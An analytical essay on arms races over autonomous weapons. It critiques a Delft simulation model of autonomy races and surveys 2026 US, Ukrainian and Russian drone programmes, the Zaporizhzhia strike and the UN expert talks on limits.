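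Richardson found support for the equations in the exponential growth of the two European alliances' military spending from 1908 to 1914. But Smith points out that spending can also grow this way because of politics within each country, or because both rivals are responding to a third country. Surveys of later research found little evidence that the equations describe real rivals for long. India and Pakistan fitted them better than most from 1962 to 1997, but then seem to have stopped fitting.

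### A race that neither side wants

*A Microcomputer Workshop Exploring The Dynamics of Arms Races* (Kreutzer, 1985) describes an MIT teaching model that added delays and mistakes to this tradition. Two countries start with 100 units of arms each, and each wants only to match the other. If one overestimates the other's arms by 10%, it builds up to what it wrongly believes is parity. The other country then catches up, the first overestimates again, and the race continues.

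Two countries may still race even if each wants fewer arms than the other. In another of Kreutzer's runs, each aimed for 15% less than the other had, and they still raced. For example, if each overestimates its rival's arms by 10% and underestimates its own by 10%, its real target is 0.85 × 1.1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.04 times what the rival has, so both keep building. When both aimed for 50% less, the race ended.

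### What the Dutch model adds

*Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), a master's thesis for Delft University of Technology, expanded Kreutzer's model to cover autonomous weapons. Wilmes and van Waas published a shorter account, *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (2024), in a NATO review. The model has two imaginary states. State A leads, with a larger economy and better technology, while State B is poorer but growing faster.

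Each state repeatedly estimates how many autonomous systems its rival has or is developing. It multiplies this number by the margin of superiority it wants, and orders enough systems to make up any shortfall. If state A wants a margin of 1.5 and thinks state B has 1,000 systems, A aims for 1,500. If A believes it already has 1,200, it orders 300.

The margin depends on quality as well as numbers. When B's systems become more effective relative to A's, A wants more systems to compensate. Effectiveness depends on both the level of autonomy and the sophistication of other technology, such as sensors. Both improve over time along an S-shaped curve, but only new systems have the latest technology, so the average quality of a large, old stock rises slowly.

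Money and people limit what a state can do. If its budget can't pay for the systems it wants, it spends a larger share of its GDP on defence. Every system also needs operators and maintainers, whom the state has to recruit, train and pay. Less autonomous systems need more of them.

Many of these quantities are uncertain, so Wilmes gave each a range. The table shows some of the most important.

| | Leading state A | Rising state B |
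|---|---|---|
| Autonomous systems at the start | 1,000–5,000 | 100–1,500 |
| GDP at the start | $2–20 trillion | $0.8–2 trillion |
| GDP growth per year | 1–7% | 5–10% |
| Basic number of operators per system | 0.5–10 | 0.01–2 |
| Cost per person | $50,000–250,000 | $10,000–100,000 |
| Error in estimating the rival's systems | Up to 25% either way | Up to 25% either way |

Wilmes assumed that A would insist on more human control for ethical reasons, and modeled this as more operators per system and longer training. At the middle of the ranges, A needs about five operators per system and B needs one. Each of A's operators also costs more, so the operators for one system cost A about $790,000 and B about $55,000. That is a fourteenfold difference, while A's economy is only about eight times as large as B's at the start. The model therefore puts A at a serious disadvantage in any contest over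 the number of systems.

### Five thousand rivalries

Wilmes ran the model 5,000 times without any policy, each time with a different combination of values from these ranges. Latin hypercube sampling divides each range into equal slices and draws from every slice, so the runs cover each range evenly. This helps show which outcomes the model can produce, but it treats likely and unlikely combinations alike. If 40% of runs became races, two real rivals would not necessarily have a 40% chance of racing.

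In the thesis, a run counts as an arms race if either state's defence spending, measured as a share of GDP, rises by more than 50% within five years. An increase from 2% to 3.1% of GDP would count. If B's economy grew by 10% a year, B could spend 61% more money after five years without changing its share, and this would not count. A gradual build-up can also fall outside the definition. A state that raised its share by 8% a year would stay below the threshold, with a 47% rise over five years, but after thirty years its share would be ten times the original.

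On the other hand, the definition includes build-ups that only one state takes part in, though the word "race" fits poorly when the rival hardly responds. Both states pass the threshold in about 79% of the races, only A does in 9%, and only B does in 13%.

### The results

A state wins a run if, after thirty years, its number of systems multiplied by their average effectiveness is higher than its rival's. A state with 3,000 systems at an effectiveness of 0.8 would beat one with 4,000 at 0.5. The table gives the results that Wilmes and van Waas published for each policy.

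| Policy | Runs that become races | Races A wins | Races B wins | Runs without a race that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 74% | 50% |
| Both accept a cap at level five | 29% | 12% | 88% | 49% |
| A hinders B's development | 10% | 87% | 13% | 85% |
| Each hinders the other | 0% | – | – | 97% |

The cap on autonomy is level five of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, where a machine carries out its own suggestion only after a person approves. To hinder B, A cuts off B's military funding once B has as many systems as A, and cuts off B's access to skilled researchers and critical components once B's systems are as good as A's.

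Without a policy, A wins 22% of the races that both states join, 24% of those only A joins and 32% of those only B joins. The simple average is 26%, but most races involve both states, so weighting the figures by how common each kind of race is gives 24%, which matches the figure in the thesis.

The published figures for the cap, with races in 29% of runs and A winning 12% of them, are also averages. Wilmes tested three versions, with 1,000 runs for each policy. Races occurred in 24% of runs with a cap from the first year, 30% with a cap from year fifteen, and 32% with a cap that began once either state passed level five. A won 10%, 15% and 10% of these races. The averages hide how much timing mattered, since the first-year cap prevented 16 races in every 100 runs, twice as many as the level-five cap.

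Many of the races are also hard to believe. In 29% of the runs without a policy, at least one state spends more than 46% of its GDP on defence, a level that Wilmes calls extreme. All of these runs are races, and they make up about two-thirds or more of all the races. Only about 15% of the remaining runs are races. The extreme spending arises partly because a state that feels behind keeps raising its budget, much as countries in Richardson's model do when fatigue is too weak to stop them.

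Wilmes argues that the model is meant to find the conditions for a race, not to predict its cost. That is reasonable, but a policy's effect on these extreme runs may be weak evidence of its effect on a government that would have limited its spending to 5% of GDP.

### When races start, and whether slower reactions help

Races are more common when B starts far behind in numbers but its AI develops quickly. B invests to catch up, and since most of its systems are new, their average quality can rise faster than that of A's larger, older stock. As B approaches or overtakes A in quality, A starts building many more systems. If A keeps a narrow lead, spending often levels off.

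Races are also more common when both states react quickly. Wilmes and van Waas therefore suggest that a third party could ease tensions and persuade the rivals to wait longer before responding.

A different result casts some doubt on this advice. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, studied a version of Richardson's equations in which each country responds to both countries' arms as they were some time ago. If the delay is too long, the arms never settle, even when fatigue outweighs fear. The longest safe delay is

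τ = π[(*a* + *b*) − √((*a* + *b*)² − 4*D*)] ÷ 4*D*, where *D* = *ab* − *kl*

In the earlier example, with reactions of 0.3 and fatigue of 0.5, the limit on the delay is just under two years. With a longer delay, the countries keep correcting for a situation that has already changed, and their arms levels swing further and further above and below 50. An earlier analysis put the limit three times too high.

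The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Wilmes counted rapid increases in spending, and a state that takes longer to respond is less likely to increase its spending by half within five years. Faria and Martynyuk asked whether arms levels eventually settle. A pause might therefore help if governments use it to check their estimates, but do harm if it leads them to act on old ones.

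### Why a cap moves the contest from quality to numbers

Suppose B has 1,000 systems at level five and A's systems are at level eight. If a system's effectiveness were proportional to its autonomy level, A would need only 625 systems to match B. A cap at level five would remove A's advantage in quality, and A would need 375 more systems to keep up.

A would also need nearly 1,900 more people to crew those systems at five operators each, while B would need only 375 for the same number of systems. Personnel count toward a state's strength in the model, so recruiting can also alarm the rival. Wilmes found that under a cap, the states were partly racing to recruit.

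The runs in which A hindered B support this explanation. When A blocked only B's access to researchers and components, which reduces quality, 35% of runs still became races and A won 18% of them. When A blocked only B's funding, which reduces numbers, 14% became races and A won 54%. Lowering the quality of B's weapons gave A little benefit as long as B could still afford more of them.

The model probably exaggerates this shift, however, because its level-five cap holds back the development of a state's military AI as a whole. A real rule that a person must approve each attack would still allow better navigation, target recognition and terminal guidance. Rivals could keep competing over the quality of these, so they would have less reason to compete over numbers.

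### Does the leading state lose from a cap?

Wilmes and van Waas warn that a cap is bad for the leading state, because its share of races won falls from 26% to 12%. But there are also fewer races under a cap, and A does much better in runs without one. Its share of all wins is

- without a policy: 40% × 26% + 60% × 50% = 40%
- with a cap: 29% × 12% + 71% × 49% = 38%

The leading state, A, therefore loses almost nothing overall. In the thesis figures, its share of all runs is about 40% both without a cap and with one from the first year. Only the cap that starts after a state has passed level five makes much difference, reducing A's share to about 36%.

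A probably does worse in races under the cap because the cap changes which runs become races. If the cap prevents many of the races that A would have won, A wins a smaller share of the remaining ones even though it is no weaker. This undermines the claim in Wilmes's thesis abstract that the leading state "now loses both racing and non-racing scenarios". A also wins about half of the runs without a race under any version of the cap, as it does with no policy.

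A similar problem affects the advice that A should stay out of races because it usually loses them. Races tend to happen in runs where B's technology improves quickly, which would help B win whether or not anyone raced. To find out whether racing itself hurts A, a researcher would have to repeat the same runs while preventing A from responding.

### Two claims that do not match the figures

In the results section of their 2024 paper, Wilmes and van Waas report that around 40% of simulation runs led to arms races. In the abstract, they write that "most simulation runs lead to arms races", except when the leading state keeps a strong economy and the rising state cannot develop advanced systems. Both statements could be true if "most" refers only to runs outside that exception, but the exception would then have to cover more than a fifth of all runs. They do not give its size, so the 40% figure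 is the better summary.

The other discrepancy matters more for policy. In their discussion, Wilmes and van Waas argue that a cap forces states to compete over numbers, which "exacerbates arms races" in the model. Yet their table shows fewer races with a cap (29%) than without one (40%). The thesis contains the same conflict. Its text explains why a cap from the first year causes slightly more races than no policy, but its table shows that this version causes the fewest races of the three.

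The tables are more credible here because the thesis reports elsewhere that the early cap reduces races by 40%, which matches the fall from 40% to 24% of runs. The discussion may describe an earlier set of results. It could also mean that the remaining races are more intense, with more weapons, but the published figures do not measure this. On the evidence given, a cap in this model makes races less common and shifts some of the competition to the number of weapons.

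### Equal gains from every level

In the model, each level of autonomy adds the same amount to effectiveness, so going from level nine to ten helps as much as going from one to two. Wilmes calls the scale ordinal, but an ordinal scale only ranks the levels, so equal steps are an extra assumption. Wilmes doubts in the thesis that this assumption is realistic. A computer that begins to offer its operator a list of options is a considerable help, while one that starts to ignore its operator may not be much more useful than before. The S-shaped curve in the technology part of the model describes how quickly autonomy improves over the years, so it does not make higher levels add less to effectiveness.

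The model assumes that each level adds the same effectiveness, which makes a cap more disruptive than it would be if gains shrank at higher levels. In the earlier example, A's systems were at level eight and B's at level five, and a cap forced A to add 375 systems. If a system instead reached 80% of maximum effectiveness at level five and 95% at level eight, A would need 842 systems without the cap and 1,000 with it, an increase of only 158. Diminishing returns would therefore weaken the shift towards fielding more systems. But if the step beyond level five brought an unusually large gain, as it might under heavy jamming, the cap would cause a bigger shift than the model shows.

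The model also counts human control almost entirely as a cost. Its operators need pay and training, but they never stop an attack on a friendly aircraft or notice that a target is a decoy. Wilmes and van Waas rely on this assumption when they suggest that the leading state might reconsider its ethical standards if those standards hold it back too much. If operators prevented enough mistakes, a state with more operators could have the more effective force.

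### No war, no diplomacy and no cost to interference

Neither state can fight a war in the model, so the winner is the one with the stronger force on paper after thirty years. The model does not test whether that force would win a battle, and states lose weapons only to age. Wilmes acknowledges that the results apply only if neither state is at war. This limits what we can learn from them about a country like Ukraine, which loses weapons constantly and chooses new ones based on what works at the front.

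The omission also makes hindering look safer than it is. The methods Wilmes and van Waas mention include trade embargoes, disinformation to turn the rival's public against "killer robots", and luring away or even killing its scientists. In the model, these methods always work and cost nothing, and B can never respond with force, whereas in reality an assassination could start a war.

Even partial failure of hindering would make a large difference. If hindering worked half the time and had no effect otherwise, about 25% of runs would become races, roughly the same as with a cap from the first year. The cap result also relies on a generous assumption, that both states always obey the cap. It is even less surprising that races disappear when each state hinders the other, since each can cut off the other's military funding and a race by definition requires a steep rise in spending. Wilmes writes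 that this result "is to be expected".

The model leaves out diplomacy, so a state can only build, accept a cap or interfere. It can't ask its rival for an explanation, offer an inspection or trade concessions. This probably makes races more common than they would be between governments that talk, although talks can also fail and leave both sides more suspicious. The model also treats defensive and offensive weapons alike, so it can't test a cap that exempts missile interceptors.

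Wilmes published the model and its code, so other researchers could test many of these assumptions. Letting the gains shrink at higher levels would be the most useful change, because it would show how much of the shift to numbers depends on giving every level the same value.

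## Are states racing for autonomy now?

In the Dutch model, an arms race occurs when defence spending's share of GDP rises by more than half within five years. That threshold is hard to apply to real budgets because they pay for fuel and pensions as well as drones. Better evidence of a race for autonomy would be a state spending more on autonomous weapons after a rival does. The evidence would be stronger if officials said they were reacting to the rival, and if weapons in the field were taking over more of each attack. None of these signs is conclusive by itself, since cheaper computers or an official's wish for a bigger budget could also produce them.

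Trends in total military budgets are mixed. SIPRI estimates that in 2024 Russia spent about 7% of its GDP on its military and Ukraine about 34%. Both shares had risen by well over half since 2021, but the increases were due to the war, which the Dutch model leaves out. China's official defence budget has been growing by about 7% a year. At that rate it would be 40% larger after five years, but its share of GDP would rise much less because the economy is also growing. The Congressional Research Service puts the American request for 2027 at $1.45 trillion, 44% above the 2026 budget. If Congress had agreed to it, that increase would have nearly met the Dutch test in a single year.

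### America's $54.6 billion request

The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, set up in 2025, received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for up to $54.6 billion for the group, about 240 times as much, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), this appeared to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The group's request made up most of the $75 billion sought for drones and defences against them.

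Little of this money was specifically for autonomy, despite the group's name. The Pentagon told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion would cover "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, training and maintenance. The total therefore includes drones that a pilot steers by hand as well as those that pick their own targets. The request also combined work that the department had previously overseen separately, so the jump probably exaggerates the growth in drone spending too.

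Congress has not provided most of the money either. The administration wanted $350 billion of its defence budget to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. By August, none of the congressional spending bills included that money, and Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (2026) listed the group's $54.6 billion among the biggest losses. The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for the group, more than four times its 2026 budget but less than 2% of the request. Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reported on 23 November that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, thought Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation and expected the final defence total to be closer to $1 trillion.

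American officials have also changed their reasons for wanting these weapons. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field large numbers of cheap drones, as a counter to China. The programme struggled, and the Pentagon folded it into the new group in late 2025 (Defense One, 2026). Replicator had promised "multiple thousands" of drones but delivered only hundreds, according to *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026). If China was trying to match the drones America actually fielded, it had few to match.

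In 2026 officials talked more about Ukraine. One told DefenseScoop that the United States needed to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that he presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. Hegseth said the lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt".

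The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the target for its first operations, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Creating the command properly requires legislation, though according to the memo the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than America does, for instance by not firing million-dollar missiles at cheap drones. A state could do this with remotely piloted drones, without increasing autonomy.

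Rivals still matter politically. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies its spending by the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and lists drones among its priorities. The White House memorandum of June also cited competitors' use of AI. But both documents discuss rivals only in general terms, and neither cites a rival weapon that needs less human control than American ones as a reason the United States needs an equivalent.

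### Ukraine opens its battlefield data

Ukrainian officials have been much more explicit. On 12 March 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could train drone AI on Ukraine's battlefield data, as Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reported. The data include millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights. In the Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world*, Fedorov said Ukraine had to defeat Russia "in every technological cycle" and called AI one of the main areas of competition. The stated aim was to make drones and other systems more autonomous.

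This states the motive clearly, but Fedorov described autonomy as a way for drones to detect targets faster, analyse the situation and "help inform decisions". A person can still make the decision to attack in each case. Software that finds targets in drone video for DELTA, a Ukrainian battlefield information system, is already trained on the data. A better version of that software would find a tank faster without moving any weapon past level five on the 1978 scale.

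Steckler and Winter-Levy also interpret the offer as a way for a weaker country to make itself useful to its allies, and think Kyiv's immediate goal is to keep American military support. Partners can train models on the videos but cannot take copies away, so they have to keep dealing with Ukraine. American and Israeli combat data come largely from overhead surveillance and fights with weaker opponents, so Ukraine's record of a war between two large armies is hard to replace. Ukraine can have this motive and also want to outpace Russia, since it needs its allies' help to do that.

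The policy continued after its author, Fedorov, left office. President Zelensky dismissed him in July, and in September Fedorov launched an "Army of Robots" initiative that aims to replace people on the battlefield, according to Farrell (2026), in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*. In August, Ukraine agreed to make Britain the first foreign partner with access to its Avengers AI Labs, the platform that holds the data. According to defence ministry figures cited by Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, systems trained there analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets. Sharing the data could make British weapons more autonomous too, although Britain is not fighting Russia and does not face its jamming.

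Danylo Tsvok, who runs the AI centre at Ukraine's defence ministry, expects the contest to move from drones to the software that directs them. In an interview for *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026), he predicted a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years and said that the system with more data and a better understanding of it would have the advantage. This advantage depends on what the rival has, as in the game where falling behind hurts. Ukraine already worries about Russia's progress. A senior air defence commander told Reuters in April that Russia was increasingly using AI to plan drone and missile attacks on cities, which could greatly reduce the planning time for each strike.

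For now, Tsvok's system would recommend decisions to commanders. Ukraine keeps a human in the loop in principle, though Tsvok thought AI might eventually become too fast for people to keep up with. Most scales of weapon autonomy would barely reflect this competition, because the drones could stay at the same level while headquarters made decisions much faster.

Russia has said less about why it wants autonomy, and its government is unlikely to say it is copying Ukraine. But after Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024, Russia's defence minister announced plans for one that December. Russia seems to have been responding to Ukraine's success with drones in general, most of which had human pilots, rather than to autonomy specifically.

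### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone's software had chosen its final target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing type. Ukrainian officials and investigators believe that its operators programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software would look for something it had learned to recognize, reportedly propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there before reaching its target. The software therefore seems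 to have chosen the target, but not the building that the drone hit.

The wreckage is better evidence than most. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the report by an independent Russian news outlet, lists what Ukrainian investigators found in this and similar drones:

- They carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and are mainly for civilian robots.
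- One module was unencrypted. It held images of the terrain, which could keep the drone on course, and code that reportedly showed what kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

The drone was also flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

The missing antennas suggest that nobody could stop the attack after launch, but an old-fashioned cruise missile can also fly to fixed coordinates without a radio link. The terrain images would fit such a missile too. The evidence for target selection is the list of objects in the code, which the public knows about mainly from Ukrainian officials, who are not neutral.

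Part of the account has outside support. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones with Nvidia modules, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. But Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people did not appear in the newspaper's article. A Russian drone of this type can probably choose an object at the end of its flight. It is less certain what this drone's software was doing when it hit the building.

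The drone's level of autonomy depended on the task, although several headlines called it "fully autonomous". People chose the petrol station, so that decision was at level one on the 1978 scale. If the investigators are right, the choice of a tank was at level ten, because nobody could intervene or even learn what the software had chosen. Under the American directive, the drone might count as semi-autonomous, since the tanks at one petrol station could be described as a "specific target group" that an operator had selected. It would clearly be autonomous if it were free to attack any propane tank in the city.

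Even so, the strike suggests that weapons are moving up the scale. In December 2025, The New York Times knew of no drone in the war that automated every step of a mission. By August 2026, Ukraine said that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. According to Fedorov, Ukraine was running its own tests in Crimea of AI that selects targets independently. No deaths were reported from the Crimea tests. Public reports do not establish which country began testing first, so it is unclear whether either was copying the other.

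### China, Israel and Turkey

China matters most to American planners, but outsiders know very little about how autonomous its weapons are. In its 2019 defence white paper, China said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, warned of technological surprise and a widening gap with other militaries, and blamed the United States for intensifying competition between major powers. The warnings suggest that China feared falling behind, but they concern military technology as a whole and are now seven years old.

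China publishes a total defence budget without a separate figure for autonomous weapons, so outsiders cannot check whether its spending on them rose sharply after Replicator or the $54.6 billion request. It displayed unmanned aircraft, undersea drones and ground robots at a military parade in September 2025, but the display revealed very little about whether people or machines choose their targets. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so investigators have no wreckage like that in Zaporizhzhia to examine.

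Israel's record is longer and fits the idea of a race less well. The radar-hunting Harpy has been near the top of the 1978 scale for more than thirty years. China bought some in the 1990s and later displayed a very similar munition of its own. Other buyers include India, South Korea and Turkey. If one state's move to the top of the scale reliably started a race, the Harpy should have started one decades ago. Perhaps no race followed because the Harpy was useful against only one kind of target, or because few people saw it as a step towards anything else.

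A weapon's advertised autonomy can differ widely from its confirmed use, as a Turkish drone shows. A 2021 United Nations report linked the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM, to unsupervised attacks in Libya. STM had advertised the drone's autonomous capabilities, but after the report caused alarm, its chief executive said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. Both descriptions could be true of different modes or functions, and neither establishes what happened in Libya.

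*Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), an AFP report that Gulf News carried in November, says that autonomous weapons are not yet in widespread use, but that analysts have noted that Russia has used them in Ukraine and the United States has used them in attacks on Iran. It does not name any American weapon. One expert it quotes, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, was more concerned about the software that generates targets, and said the United States had struck as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran. That figure does not show how much the weapons themselves decided.

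The table separates what is well established from what somebody has only reported or displayed.

| Weapon | What it does without a person | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drones with terminal guidance, Ukraine and Russia | Steers the final dive at a target a person chose | Confirmed, in use at scale |
| Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode, United States | Selects and fires at incoming objects while a crew can stop it | Confirmed for decades |
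| Harpy, Israel | Finds and attacks a radar | Confirmed capability |
| Molniya with an Nvidia module, Russia | Picks an object at a site people chose | Wreckage, mostly interpreted by Ukrainian officials |
| Drones on test in Crimea, Ukraine | Selects targets | A former minister's statement |
| Unnamed systems in Iran, United States | Unclear | Analysts cited by Gulf News |
| Kargu-2, Turkey | Possibly selects targets | Suggested by a UN report; the maker denied it |
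| Unmanned systems on parade, China | Unknown | Display only |

Armies have recently adopted only one type in the table in very large numbers, and with that type a person chooses the target. Hunder wrote in June that pilots still flew most drones in Ukraine. Ukrainian soldiers said in October that people still decided whether to attack, according to Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026).

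### Is "arms race" the right description?

In a joint statement in August, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, said that "a race towards greater autonomy in weapons systems is already well underway". Both want new international limits, and talk of a race makes the need for them sound more urgent.

Paul Scharre argued in a 2021 essay, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race. He described AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile. Armies adopted engines because they were useful, and would have done so even if their rivals had been slow to.

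The spending argument is still fairly strong. The $54.6 billion request was under 4% of the total defence request, and the $1 billion in the House bill would be about 0.1% of a $1 trillion budget. But spending is a poor measure of competition over software. At $100 each, guidance modules for a million drones would cost $100 million, a tenth of what one office would get under the House bill. Two states could compete intensely over autonomy for years without a visible change in their budgets.

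A better sceptical argument is that armies may want autonomy for reasons other than a rival's autonomy. Steckler and Winter-Levy write that the radio link accounts for most failed drone missions, so each army would want guidance software even if the other had none. The technology is also cheap and easy to get. Nvidia does not sell its Jetson Orin computer in Russia, but it is available there through resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). And armies do not always respond to jamming with autonomy. The first phase of a Pentagon competition for drone contracts worth more than $1 billion ended in March, and the winner was SkyFall, a Ukrainian company whose piloted drones use fibre-optic cables to avoid jamming.

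Russia and Ukraine are in an arms race by the ordinary definition, even if one side improves its jammers and the other its software. Russia jams Ukrainian drones, Ukraine adds guidance software, and Russia has to find another defence. But this is not mainly a race for autonomy, because Ukraine would want most of its guidance software for as long as Russia kept its jammers.

The competition over command software that Tsvok describes is the part of the war that looks most like a race for autonomy. Each side wants its software to be faster than the other's. When a Russian system plans raids more quickly, Ukraine has less time to prepare, and faster Ukrainian software directly counters that. This competition is still at an early stage and mostly involves software that advises commanders.

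The evidence for a race between the United States and China is much weaker. Each country names the other as a threat, and American officials designed Replicator with China in mind. But Replicator delivered few drones, Congress has not funded most of the very large budget request that followed, and China's spending on autonomy is unknown. Cheap drones and the example of Ukraine explain most of what the United States has done since 2025 at least as well as China's autonomous weapons do.

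A race could still develop from this, because a rival may react to announcements before it knows what came of them. Chinese planners can read that the Pentagon asked for 240 times as much money for "autonomous warfare" and is creating a command with that name. They may give less weight to reports that much of the money was for ordinary drones, or that Congress has so far declined to provide it. Scharre thought that believing in an arms race was itself dangerous, because it could lead governments to test weapons less thoroughly.

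## Could a limit written in levels of autonomy slow a race?

If states arm because of what they believe a rival is building, an agreed limit could slow them by giving each less to fear. How well the limit holds depends partly on where it is set. In the first four-level race, the imaginary states A and B both climbed to level 2 and ended at −7. Suppose they agree to stay at level 0. Each now gets 0, but either could get 5 by secretly building to level 2. If they instead agree to a cap of level 1, each gets −3.5, and a state that secretly moves to level 2 gains only 1, because the second step adds less than the first.

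Suppose inspectors catch half of all cheating. The punishment would have to exceed 10 to protect the ban, but only 2 to protect the cap. The cap prevents half of the losses from the race and needs a fifth of the punishment. This result depends on invented payoffs and on diminishing returns from autonomy. If the first forbidden step were the most valuable one, a cap just below it would be very hard to keep. Letting a weapon choose its own target might be such a step under heavy jamming.

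In the other race, where the harm comes from falling behind, neither state wants to break a limit that its rival respects. The agreement fails if the states can't tell whether both are respecting it.

### Four ways to write a limit

An autonomy cap sets a maximum level, so it needs a scale that everyone accepts. The other common kinds of limit do not.

| Limit | Example | Needs a scale? | What inspectors must find out |
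|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum level | No weapon above level five on the 1978 scale | Yes | The level of each weapon in each function |
| Required human act | A person approves every attack | No | Whether somebody approved each attack beforehand |
| Banned targets | No autonomous attacks on people | No | What the weapon can recognize and attack |
| Area and duration | At most ten minutes of searching inside a marked zone | No | Where and for how long the weapon searches |

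Requiring a person to approve every attack sets the same limit as level five on the 1978 scale, but negotiators have to agree only on that limit, not on the other levels. The weakness of this rule is that a person can satisfy it by approving attacks hastily.

A ban on autonomous attacks on people would apply regardless of a weapon's sophistication. It would outlaw a crude sentry gun that fires at anyone who crosses a fence but leave the radar-hunting Harpy legal. However, a drone that recognizes only vehicles still kills the people inside them, so the drafters would have to decide whether the ban depends on what a weapon aims at or whom it is likely to kill.

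Limits on area and duration use units that already exist. Suppose a munition flies at 100 kilometres an hour and its camera covers a strip one kilometre wide. It can search about 17 square kilometres in ten minutes and 250 in two and a half hours. Its software and level of autonomy are the same in both cases, but the longer flight gives it fifteen times as much ground on which to find the wrong target. Any particular time limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but governments can agree on how to measure it.

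### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

The best-known proposal in the Geneva talks combines several of these forms. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit unpredictable systems and systems that target people, and to regulate the others so that humans keep control, according to Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*. The UN secretary-general and the ICRC repeated the call for both bans in August 2026. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes unpredictable systems as weapons whose operators cannot predict the outcome of using force.

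The proposal avoids autonomy levels, but predictability is also a matter of degree. Lawyers would disagree about whether a Harpy is predictable enough, since its crew does not know which radar it will hit. A ban on unpredictable weapons therefore also needs a threshold, and a state could argue about it for as long as it could argue about level five. The ban on targeting people is much clearer, which may be why campaigners emphasize it so much.

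### What the experts agreed in September

The characterization of lethal autonomous weapons that government experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 is a yes-or-no test, with no levels. Before the adoption, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that delegations should read it as a test of what a system is capable of doing, according to the United Nations transcript of the meeting. The group had considered but not adopted wording about a system's purpose or primary function. A gun with an automatic mode would therefore meet the test even if its crew always used the manual mode.

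The chair also clarified that the exclusion for weapons that attack a "specific group of targets" applies only if the people planning or carrying out the attack determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. It does not apply if they give the weapon only a class of targets and the weapon picks among them. This is close to the American directive's distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank.

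Other parts of the wording are looser. Earlier drafts described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components, while the final version says only that they operate together. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the example of a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the station, so the old wording would have excluded the station. Under the new wording, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it can supply data to one, and its owner might then have to put it through a legal review. The chair thought the two versions meant the same thing.

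On the last day of talks, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed from the report, including a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had selected, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post investigation. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), from the Chinese state agency Xinhua, relays that they also removed requirements that systems work predictably and reliably and that users consider ethics. The two countries brought about ten lawyers each, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. The Post relied on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks, so the account is fairly well supported, although China has an interest in repeating it.

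The clause on human review of targets came closest to requiring a human act. Without it, the report still calls for human control and judgment, but governments have more room to decide what those terms mean. Human Rights Watch, which supports a treaty, still called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The ICRC (2026) had said much the same of the August draft, but warned that a binding agreement would need several critical additions. By the day the experts finished, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states that would negotiate on the basis of the group's work.

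### Who wants a treaty, and who doesn't

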